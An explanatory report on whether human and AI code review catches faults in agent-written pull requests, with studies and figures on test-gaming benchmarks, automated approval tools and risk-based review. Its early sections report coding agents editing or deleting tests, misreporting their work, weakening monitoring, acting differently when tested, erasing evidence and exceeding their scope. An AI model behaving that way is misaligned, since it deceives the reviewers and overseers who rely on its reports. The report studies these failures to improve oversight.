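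*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made it easier to count how often agents game tests. The researchers took tasks from two established coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if a test expected a function to return 4, the altered version might expect 5. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut.

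When the researchers altered a single expected result, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on realistic projects with many files, but only 2.9% of the simpler, single-file tasks. When tests contradicted each other, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly took shortcuts by editing the tests. OpenAI's models more often used other shortcuts as well, so a reviewer who checked only for edited tests would have missed some of the shortcuts.

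Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce gaming:

- **Stricter instructions** cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on single-file tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger ones.
- **Hiding the tests** reduced gaming to almost nothing, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
- **Letting the agent stop and ask for a person** cut the rate on the larger tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

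The effect of letting agents stop suggests that GPT-5 and o3 often gamed the tests because they had no other way to finish. An agent trying to conceal something would have less reason to stop.

These rates come from tasks that agents had no honest way to pass, and such tasks should be much rarer in ordinary work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites the research group Transluce's analysis of real coding sessions. Nearly 2% of the sessions in one public dataset included a severe case of an agent misreporting its success, and a similar share included a severe case of an agent weakening a review or monitoring process. At those rates, a team that runs hundreds of sessions a week could expect several such cases.

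### Newer models

The 2026 measurements used different tasks and definitions, so the rates don't form a trend.

| Model | What was measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to game an early version of MirrorCode, a set of tasks (METR, cited by Rogero) | About 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gaming on impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20% when told not to |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Shortcuts across an unfinished benchmark | About 30% |
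| Claude Fable 5.2 | Shortcuts across the same benchmark | About 10% |

The Mythos Preview figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model. They were lower than those for all of Anthropic's earlier models on the same problems. The digest also lists deleting failing tests among the model's observed faults, but mentions no clear deception unrelated to its task.

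The last two rows come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which describes its results as very tentative. In one of the test environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

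If that result holds up, low rates in tests may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. The system card for Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with different safeguards) gives some support for this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the card's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but points out that the card gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. A model that behaves better when tested might also behave better when it expects a reviewer to read a file, but neither source examined that.

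peralice also found Fable 5.2 misreporting its own work. It said that its solutions used certain numbers when the code contained slightly different ones, which changed what the solution did. The transcripts looked so honest that peralice at first suspected a fault in the grading. A reviewer who relied on the agent's description could easily make the same mistake.

Models seem to have become more honest about failed work overall. When asked to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time, according to an agency blog's summary of the June 2026 system card (Digital Applied, 2026).

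A model's general ability has no clear relationship to how often it games tests. Rogero cites two studies that found more gaming by more capable models, though in each study one company's models were an exception. A third study he cites found less gaming by more capable models.

### Developers' assessments of deliberate harm

Developers also assess whether a model might deliberately sabotage work or evade oversight. Anthropic published a pilot assessment in 2025 that judged the risk of sabotage to be very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed the assessment and agreed with its judgment of the risk, but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

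Later assessments moved towards a higher risk. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, found no dangerous, coherent goals in Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) doubted the strength of the reasoning in several places and disagreed most about how sensitive Anthropic's tests were. A test that isn't sensitive enough could miss a problem.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk for Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic had seen the model take unwanted actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, actively obscure what it was doing. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk as low rather than very low.

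Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But it acknowledges that models may be better at acting covertly and may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

The same report lists pull request reviews as one of several safeguards that can block harmful actions inside Anthropic, along with isolating models from other systems. But Claude writes most of the company's merged code, so how well reviews work as a safeguard depends partly on whether people read the tests, lockfiles and workflow files in Claude's pull requests.

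OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI relies mainly on the model being well aligned and treats monitoring of its reasoning as an extra layer. Transformer adds that the system card contains extensive evidence that Astra is better aligned than earlier models.

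In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that safety head Saachi Jain said the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers.

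An agent that goes beyond its task may change files the reviewer didn't expect, and if its report leaves them out, the reviewer has no reason to look for them. The public accounts don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra hid changes in neglected files, and OpenAI detected both weaknesses before release.

### Could training teach an agent what people skip?

An agent could learn to exploit weak review without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains an agent partly on whether people approve its changes. Reviewers reject 60% of changes with a fault in a source file but only 10% of those with a fault in a test, because they rarely read the tests. Training would then discourage faults in source files six times as often as faults in tests. If weakening tests also helped changes pass their automated checks, training could encourage it. The agent would then put shortcuts where people don't look,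 even if it had no concept of a reviewer.

METR describes a similar risk with automated monitors. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor detects gaming, the model has an incentive to game in ways the monitor misses. METR also expects models to learn to convince whoever judges their work, including humans.

Some experiments support parts of this argument. Rogero describes one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed. Rogero also cites an Anthropic experiment in which learning to game tasks made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. A model that starts by gaming tasks openly might therefore later conceal it.

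Agents can also exploit weak supervision without further training. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) studied how agents behave when users keep asking for a better score but don't inspect the work. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both began exploiting the answers available to them within ten rounds of requests.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent trained on human approval learns which files people skip. It could learn this only if the approvals used in training consistently reflected reviewers' habits. Reviewers on some projects read tests carefully, so the signal could be too weak to learn from if the training data came from many teams. Automated graders may also miss different problems than people do.

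### Do logs and later audits solve the problem?

One reply is that agents leave more evidence than most human developers. The diff stays in the project's history, later tests may expose a fault, and the agent's log can record what it tried first. Even months after the merge, a reviewer could use the log to check whether the agent had weakened a test.

Such audits are possible on a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But its first, narrower search had missed one of the four, which happened in January and was discovered only in August.

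Traces help only if someone examines them in time. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before a crash in July 2026 alerted staff. Automated searches can also miss gaming. When Zhong and colleagues used AI models to look for it in transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of cases in the single-file tasks but only 42–65% in the larger ones. Logs and audits are therefore more useful for explaining a bad change afterwards than for stopping it from being merged.

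### Has an agent chosen a file because nobody reads it?

No public case seems to show a coding agent exploiting weak review itself. The agents in *ImpossibleBench* edited tests, but those tests also determined whether the agents passed, which is enough to explain why they chose to edit them.

The clearest case of concealment comes from METR's 2026 tests. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had done the task. This was more than an honest mistake, but the model erased the evidence rather than hiding it where reviewers rarely look. METR's researchers saw no reason for alarm yet, partly because they didn't think current models could hide serious misbehaviour on a large scale.

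No coding agent is known to have exploited weak review, but this is only modest reassurance because public pull requests rarely include the evidence needed to recognise a case. An experiment could give agents the same tasks and randomly vary whether they are told that a person will read the tests. If faults moved into the tests only when agents expected nobody to read them, that would be good evidence that weak review affected where agents put faults.

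## Can AI reviewers cover what people do not read?

An AI reviewer can protect a low-scrutiny zone only if it reads the files there, and it adds little if it misses the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. It seems well suited to files that people skip, because it can read its fortieth pull request of the day as closely as its first. Many projects already depend on AI reviewers. In the AIDev data that Duma and colleagues examined, AI systems were the only visible reviewers of 23% of agents' pull requests.

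### How an AI reviewer works

Anthropic's Code Review normally starts when someone opens a pull request on GitHub. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem, such as a logic error or a security vulnerability. Agents then check each suspected bug against how the code behaves, to filter out false alarms. The system removes duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, according to the product's documentation, *Code Review*. On Ana's pull request, an agent looking for unusual inputs might have found the failure on an empty image before Ben did.

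When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it reported that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* also describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a production service from authenticating users. Code Review flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone.

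Low-scrutiny zones need catches like that, but the rise to 54% doesn't show how common such catches are. A comment can be wrong, trivial, or about a bug the tests would have found anyway. The percentage also doesn't account for faults that Claude and the human reviewers both missed. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms are rare, though someone who ignores a wrong comment may not bother to mark it. Better evidence would come from planting bugs to see how many the reviewers catch, or from counting the bugs that reached users before and after the change.

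False alarms are a serious problem for some models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often judged correct code to be faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

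Suppose a model catches every fault but also rejects 30% of sound changes. If ten of 100 changes are faulty, it will reject those ten and 27 sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of its rejections will be wrong. Developers who get used to false rejections may start to ignore the model.

### Merge rates with and without people

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, April 2026) is more pessimistic about AI review. The researchers started with 3,109 AIDev pull requests that had review comments. Their main comparison used the 2,456 where reviewers had only commented, without approving the change or formally requesting revisions.

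| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers only | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Where both had commented, projects merged 61% to 68%. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people.

That may be true, but merge rates are weak evidence for it. Part of a reviewer's job is to stop bad changes, so a low merge rate could mean that the reviewer is doing well, and a tool that praised everything might have a higher rate.

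Selection could also produce the whole gap. Suppose maintainers want 120 of 200 pull requests and have little interest in the other 80. They merge three-quarters of the ones they want and a quarter of the rest, regardless of what reviewers write. An AI reviewer comments on all 200, while people comment on 80 of the wanted ones and 20 of the others. Maintainers would then merge 65 of the 100 pull requests with human comments and 45 of the 100 with only AI comments.

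To assess whether the comments were useful, the researchers also took the 98 pull requests that had only AI comments and that projects had closed without merging, and calculated the share of comments with keywords about matters such as crashes, security or performance. In 60% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments contained any of these keywords. A keyword search can miss good comments, though. Ana needed to hear "This would pass even if the photograph were still blurred" about a weak test, but that comment might not contain any of the keywords.

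The study didn't calculate the same share for merged pull requests, so it can't show that poor comments led projects to abandon changes. Some of the 13 tools, including the GitHub bot that reviewed 36 of the 98, are better described as security scanners than as AI reviewers. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a larger analysis with a more direct measure. In that analysis, developers acted on 60% of human comments but 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from automated reviewers, depending on the tool.

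### What developers report

Developers who use AI review mostly like it. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and received 2,590 survey responses between July and August 2026. About 82% of respondents had used AI to review code. Asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made reviews faster and 11% said it had made them slower.

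Yet people who had used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than people who hadn't. Newman and colleagues think this is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The comparison also has limited power to detect a benefit, because 93% of respondents had seen an AI reviewer comment on pull requests they were reviewing.

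AI comments also create some work. Twenty-eight percent of respondents found the comments hard or slow to verify at least half the time. One interviewee described comments that seem plausible but make no sense, and that lead people to introduce problems into working code.

Missed issues are probably a bigger risk for files that people skip. Among respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried equally often that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents had found helpful ways to deal with most problems with AI review, such as giving the tool project-specific instructions, but not with overreliance.

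The most helpful practice overall was for authors to check their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking anyone else to review them. This at least puts the effort on the person who wants the change. But if the author's AI reviewer never opens the lockfile, checking earlier won't help with that file.

### The files AI reviewers skip

Popular AI reviewers skip many of the files that people skip. Copilot's code review covers code in any language, according to GitHub, but leaves out dependency management files. GitHub's *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* lists examples, including the lockfiles of npm, Cargo and Pipenv. The list also includes some manifests and build scripts, and the settings file for Jest, a JavaScript testing tool. CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI reviewer, gives its own defaults in *Path-based review instructions*.

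| Kind of file | Copilot code review | CodeRabbit | Anthropic's Code Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfiles | Skipped | Skipped by default | No default exclusion listed, but suggested as something to skip |
| Manifests and build scripts | Some skipped | Not on the default skip list | No default exclusion listed |
| Generated code | Skipped in common locations | Skipped by default in common locations | Suggested as something to skip |
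| Workflow files | Not among the listed examples | Not on the default skip list | No default exclusion listed |

Anthropic's documentation suggests having its AI reviewer skip branches created by machines, which could include Dependabot's updates. By default, the reviewer looks for bugs that would break the product and doesn't report missing tests.

On Ana's pull request, Copilot would have skipped 610 of the 674 changed lines. CodeRabbit would have skipped the same 610 lines and the sample photograph. By default, CodeRabbit also skips compressed files in the .xz format, which the xz attacker used for some of the malicious test data, though a language model probably couldn't have made sense of those bytes anyway.

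These defaults are reasonable because a language model, like a person, can't verify a checksum by reading it, and having a model read hundreds of machine-written lines costs money. But an AI reviewer could notice an unfamiliar package name or a suspicious download address.

The defaults may also mislead reviewers about what the tool has covered. CodeRabbit leaves skipped files out of its pull request summary, and GitHub often hides their diffs. If Ben worked from that summary, he could approve the pull request without noticing that the lockfile had changed. Teams can set CodeRabbit to include lockfiles, but they have to know that it skips them.

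No published study seems to measure how well AI reviewers check lockfiles, workflow files or dependency updates. The closest evidence is about instruction files, which contain a project's directions for coding agents. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 changes to such files and found that only 27.6% received a substantive comment about the file. Human reviewers questioned whether an instruction was true, necessary or out of date more often than AI reviewers did, while AI reviewers concentrated on formatting and the syntax of code examples.

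No test fails when an instruction file is wrong, so a reviewer has to know something about the project. This is partly true of workflow files too, although unlike instruction files, they do run. Chloe tried Ana's new step on another machine, and an AI reviewer that checked only the syntax would have been a poor substitute.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps only with faults that the first one missed:

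share of faults both miss = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss 9%. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the faults that got past the first, the second review only reduces the share of missed faults from 30% to 24%. The same problem can arise when one model writes code and a similar model reviews it, because a mistaken assumption that caused a fault could also cause the reviewing model to miss it.

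In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. Kerner (2026) notes in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. CodeRabbit sells separate AI reviewers, so it benefits if people distrust agents that review their own code. About three-quarters of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, which protects against false alarms but not against faults the reviewer misses.

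*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much models' review findings overlap. Different models reviewed 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in separate sessions. The material was apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of the errors either found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

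One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The difference may be due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than to using different models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths of the errors.

Song also cites an analysis that tested over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so shared blind spots may not disappear as models improve.

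A reviewer's ability can matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, write solutions to 116 programming problems. A model then reviewed each draft without running the code and returned a final version.

| Draft by | Reviewed by | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
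|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex improved its own drafts considerably when it reviewed them, but its reviews of Claude's drafts made the results worse overall because it broke correct solutions more often than it fixed incorrect ones. The damage might be smaller in ordinary code review, where the reviewer usually comments and someone else decides whether to change the code. The problems were also short and self-contained, with no lockfiles or build configuration.

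Models can also be too lenient when they review their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated code as more correct and less risky when it appeared to be their own. They also approved more insecure changes, especially when the code came from earlier in the same conversation. Starting the review in a new session is an easy precaution, but it may not improve accuracy much. In Song's data, it raised a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms by only 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

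### From advice to approval

When Anthropic released Code Review in March 2026, it wrote that the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". On 23 November it launched Claude Ship, which can approve them, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026). Meta's RADAR was already merging changes without human review, but Claude Ship offers automated approval to other companies as a product. LeMagIT's *Claude Ship* (2026) observes that people are no longer always involved and that Anthropic isn't the only company moving in this direction.

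Claude Ship combines Code Review with two new agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, describes what they do:

- **PR Steward** repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to review comments. It can't approve or merge anything.
- **Claude Approvals** follows a policy that the team writes in a file in its repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person for others.

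A developer can type one command to have Claude open a pull request, review it and fix the problems it finds. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, an agent may have dealt with a reviewer's comment by the time the developer returns. If policy allows it, Claude could write, review, repair and approve the same change. The person who gave the instruction might be the only human involved, and might not have read the result.

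Anthropic warns that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The company advises most customers to start in a mode where Claude Approvals only observes.

GitHub's existing rules still apply, but they may protect less than a team expects. According to an Anthropic training course, GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a project requires, so the course recommends requiring approval from code owners. On Ana's team, this would keep a person involved in changes to source, test and workflow files. But the lockfile has no owner, so if the policy treated dependency updates as routine, Claude could be the sole approver of a pull request that changed only the lockfile.

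The policy file needs an owner too. Like a workflow file, it is short and looks like routine configuration, but a careless edit could remove people from the review of many later changes. The same is true of the file that specifies what Code Review skips.

Responsibility is also unclear when nobody reads a change. LeadDev asked its survey respondents who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. About 48% named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it.

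Anthropic reports that between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests its Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. The reversal rate is better evidence than a count of comments because it measures what happened after merging. But if merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reversals would still have risen by 20%. Automated review was only part of the team's process, so other changes could explain the improvement.

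Reversals are an especially poor measure for low-scrutiny zones. People reverse a change when they notice that something has gone wrong, but a weak test or an unnecessary package can stay in a project for years without anyone noticing. The Claude Code team aims to find the least human review time that doesn't increase reversals or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). A team that relied on those two measures alone could spend less time reading tests and lockfiles without seeing any harm.

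Observe-only mode has a similar weakness. A team can compare the changes Claude would have approved with the ones its reviewers approved. High agreement would be reassuring for source code, but it would mean very little for lockfiles if the reviewers had never opened them. A better test would be to plant known faults in the lockfiles and count how many Claude flags.

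## How can human review be assigned by risk?

A team that lets software approve some changes has to decide which ones still need human review. Many teams leave that decision to each reviewer, and reviewers tend to read source code and skip tests and lockfiles. Risk-based review replaces those habits with a written rule, or with a model that estimates how much harm a change could do. Anthropic and Meta have described how they do this.

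### The Claude Code team's process

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that "did a human read the code?" is an imprecise way to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it. Their team's process, published in October 2026, has five stages:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the diff in a new session.
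2. On the pull request, several agents look for bugs and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. A failed CI run or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.
3. A classifier, which is a model that sorts changes into categories, decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two.
4. A merge queue repeats the checks with the change applied to the latest version of the code.
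5. Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do. The team can switch off a faulty feature or reverse the change.

According to paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a person must always review billing code, the program that updates Claude Code on users' computers, and CI files, whatever the classifier decides, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Under these rules, the four workflow lines in Ana's pull request would have needed a human reviewer. A pull request that changed only the lockfile might have depended on the classifier, because lockfiles aren't on paddo's list.

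The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, "who can be the author", so many could merge without independent review. It tracks progress by counting human approvals and comments and measuring how long changes wait for a person. Osmani, Lunt and Wang write that if reversals or incidents rise, the team has only moved the human work from reviewing to repairing.

### How much the fall in reversals proves

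The share of changes that the team reversed fell by more than 40% while merges more than doubled. This is good evidence that faster merging didn't cause many obvious failures. It is weaker evidence that the classifier sends the right changes to human reviewers, because the share could have fallen for other reasons.

One possible reason is a change in the mix of work. Suppose the team merged 500 complex changes and 500 routine ones in June, and later reversed 4% of the complex ones and none of the routine ones. The overall share reversed was 2%. In September it merged 500 complex changes and 1,500 routine ones, and reversed each kind at the same rate as before. The overall share would have halved to 1% because more of the changes were routine.

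A count of reversals leaves out some visible faults as well as hidden ones. If the team switches off a feature or repairs it with a new change, the original change stays in the codebase and isn't counted. The team also published its figures in mid-October, when September's changes had been in place for only a few weeks and June's for months. Unless the team counted reversals within a fixed period after each merge, that difference would make September look better.

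Over the summer, Anthropic also released newer models, and the team worked to make mistakes quick to undo. Easier reversal should, if anything, have raised the rate, which counts in the team's favour. A fairer test of the classifier would send a random sample of its "no person" changes to a reviewer anyway and count the serious faults the reviewer found.

According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewers and drops any change to a reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the reviewer's score. This is sensible, but past incidents include only the faults that somebody noticed. Clinton estimates in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

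### Criticism from outside

paddo calls the process good but objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude: "If Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it." Clinton, who is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, takes the opposite view and writes that separate review agents with narrow tasks don't share biases and blind spots. That seems too strong for agents that run on the same model, although giving each agent a narrow task probably does make their findings more varied.

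As evidence, paddo offers five weeks of logs from a personal setup in which models from other companies review code after Claude. In 51 cases, the second model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, it found at least one serious bug that Claude accepted as real after checking. In one deployment bug, an empty source of secrets passed the check that should have stopped it, so the application kept using outdated credentials.

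The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request. Some of the bugs were also new, because developers had added code between the two reviews. The logs also don't show what a second review by Claude would have found. paddo describes the numbers as "a signal, not a benchmark", which seems right. They support adding a different model to the review of important changes, but they don't show how often Anthropic's own process misses serious bugs.

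InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) points to another drawback. The team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, yet Osmani, Lunt and Wang themselves list building shared understanding as one of review's two jobs. Because most changes involve at most one person, the team has to build that understanding some other way. This may matter most for build configuration, which few developers understood well even when people wrote it.

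### How Meta decides what can go unread

Meta's RADAR depends more on fixed limits. Adams and colleagues give an example in which its risk model is set to flag 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Only the safest 5% of changes by human authors qualify for automated review by default, but the limit rises to 50% for automated sources with a good safety record.

An AI reviewer then has to classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, and files on a blocklist. It also excludes any automated source with a change that caused an incident in the previous 60 days.

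Some human-written changes can merge immediately and be reviewed by a person afterwards. This keeps the reviewer informed about the code without making the author wait. It suits changes that are easy to undo, but it offers little protection when the damage is immediate. For example, if a workflow leaks a password as soon as it merges, reviewing the workflow file the next day can't undo the leak.

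RADAR treats some low-scrutiny zones as safe. The AI reviewer's list of safe changes includes added tests. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent outages, because a weak test doesn't cause an outage by itself. But it lets a later fault through, and the incident record will probably list the change that contained the fault as the cause. Meta does block automated sources with "test" in their names, so that they can't alter the testing system without human oversight.

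Meta later relaxed the main risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety outcomes remained stable, but they report reversal and incident rates only for all 535,000 changes together, so the effect of the new threshold is unknown. They also acknowledge that engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that some reversals are only precautions.

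Clinton cites a similar result from the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Like Anthropic's figures, the downtime figure reflects faults that people notice.

### Predicting effort instead of danger

Open-source maintainers usually have no incident records to train a model on, but they do have review histories. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used 33,707 agent-written pull requests from AIDev to build a model that sorts new ones as they arrive. The model uses features such as the number of changed lines, the file types and the length of the description to predict which pull requests will be in the top fifth for review effort, measured by the number of reviews and comments.

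The model had an AUC of 0.96, which means it would rank a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Maintainers who reviewed only the 20% of pull requests it ranked highest would cover 69% of the high-effort ones. A random 20% would cover about 20% of them.

Much of this comes from size, since ranking pull requests by the number of changed lines alone scored 0.93. In projects the model hadn't seen during training, its score fell to 0.83, although size alone did much worse there (0.65). The 20% budget is also a share of pull requests, so if maintainers spend longest on those at the top of the list, reviewing them will take far more than 20% of their time.

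A bigger problem for low-scrutiny zones is that the model learns from where reviewers focused in the past. If they rarely commented on lockfiles, the model will predict that lockfile changes need little effort. A team that used those predictions to decide what to read would make it a policy to keep giving lockfiles little review.

Dao and colleagues suggest fast-tracking simple fixes, and many projects already seem to do so. About 28% of the pull requests merged within a minute of being opened. These roughly 9,500 pull requests changed critical configuration files less often than the others did (7.1% compared with 18.4%), but almost 700 of them still changed such files. Some operators may have read the code before opening the pull request, but nobody else had time to read it.

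Small changes aren't necessarily safe. A one-line change at Anthropic, for example, would have broken authentication. Anthropic reports that Code Review finds an average of 0.5 issues in pull requests under 50 lines and 7.5 in those over 1,000 lines. The small pull requests therefore have more reported issues per line, with more than one per 100 lines compared with fewer than one per 130. Fast-tracking changes because they are small could create a new low-scrutiny zone.

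Teams can reduce that risk by excluding files that control the build or bring in outside code, however short the diff. Dao and colleagues similarly suggest starting stricter screening with CI and dependency files.

### Showing reviewers a risk estimate

A risk estimate can also help the reviewer. Yu, Cogo and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, first tried an existing model that predicts which changes will introduce bugs. In Qt, 49% of the changes it flagged were defective, and it flagged 17% of all defective changes. In Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, the figures were 30% and 12%. Its AUC was 0.75 for Qt and 0.82 for Commons Lang, so it predicted bugs less reliably than Dao and colleagues' model predicted effort.

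The researchers concluded that the model would raise too many false alarms, so they built a tool called Gherald that gives reviewers background information instead. It shows how much experience the author has with the project, how often people have changed each file and function, and how many bugs each has had. In a controlled experiment, each participant ranked three small changes to Commons Lang by risk and then looked for bugs in them. The researchers balanced the two groups by experience. Only one group could see Gherald's estimates.

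| | With risk estimates (26 people) | Without (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one known bug | 13 | 5 |
| Average share of known bugs found | 30% | 12% |
| Average agreement with the actual risk order (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Known bugs found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 |

The improvements in risk ranking and in the share of bugs found were statistically significant, but the difference in speed was not (p = 0.0503). The result for bugs found is fragile because its p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.06. The researchers had hoped for 106 participants but excluded 42 of the 90 who finished, for reasons such as skipping tasks or not understanding the code.

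It is still encouraging that a few lines of background information may have more than doubled the share of bugs people found. But Gherald's formula could steer reviewers away from the files they already neglect:

file risk = log(recent changes + 2) × (recent bugs + 1) ÷ (recent changes − recent bugs + 1)

Suppose Ana's lockfile has changed 100 times recently with no recorded bugs, while the resizing code has changed ten times and had three bugs. The lockfile would score about 0.05 and the resizing code about 1.24. Ben would conclude that he should concentrate on the resizing code, which he had already done without the scores. The experiment covered only Java code, so this isn't a fault in its results. A useful score for lockfiles would need other information, such as how new a package is and how many projects use it.

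### Other ways to direct attention

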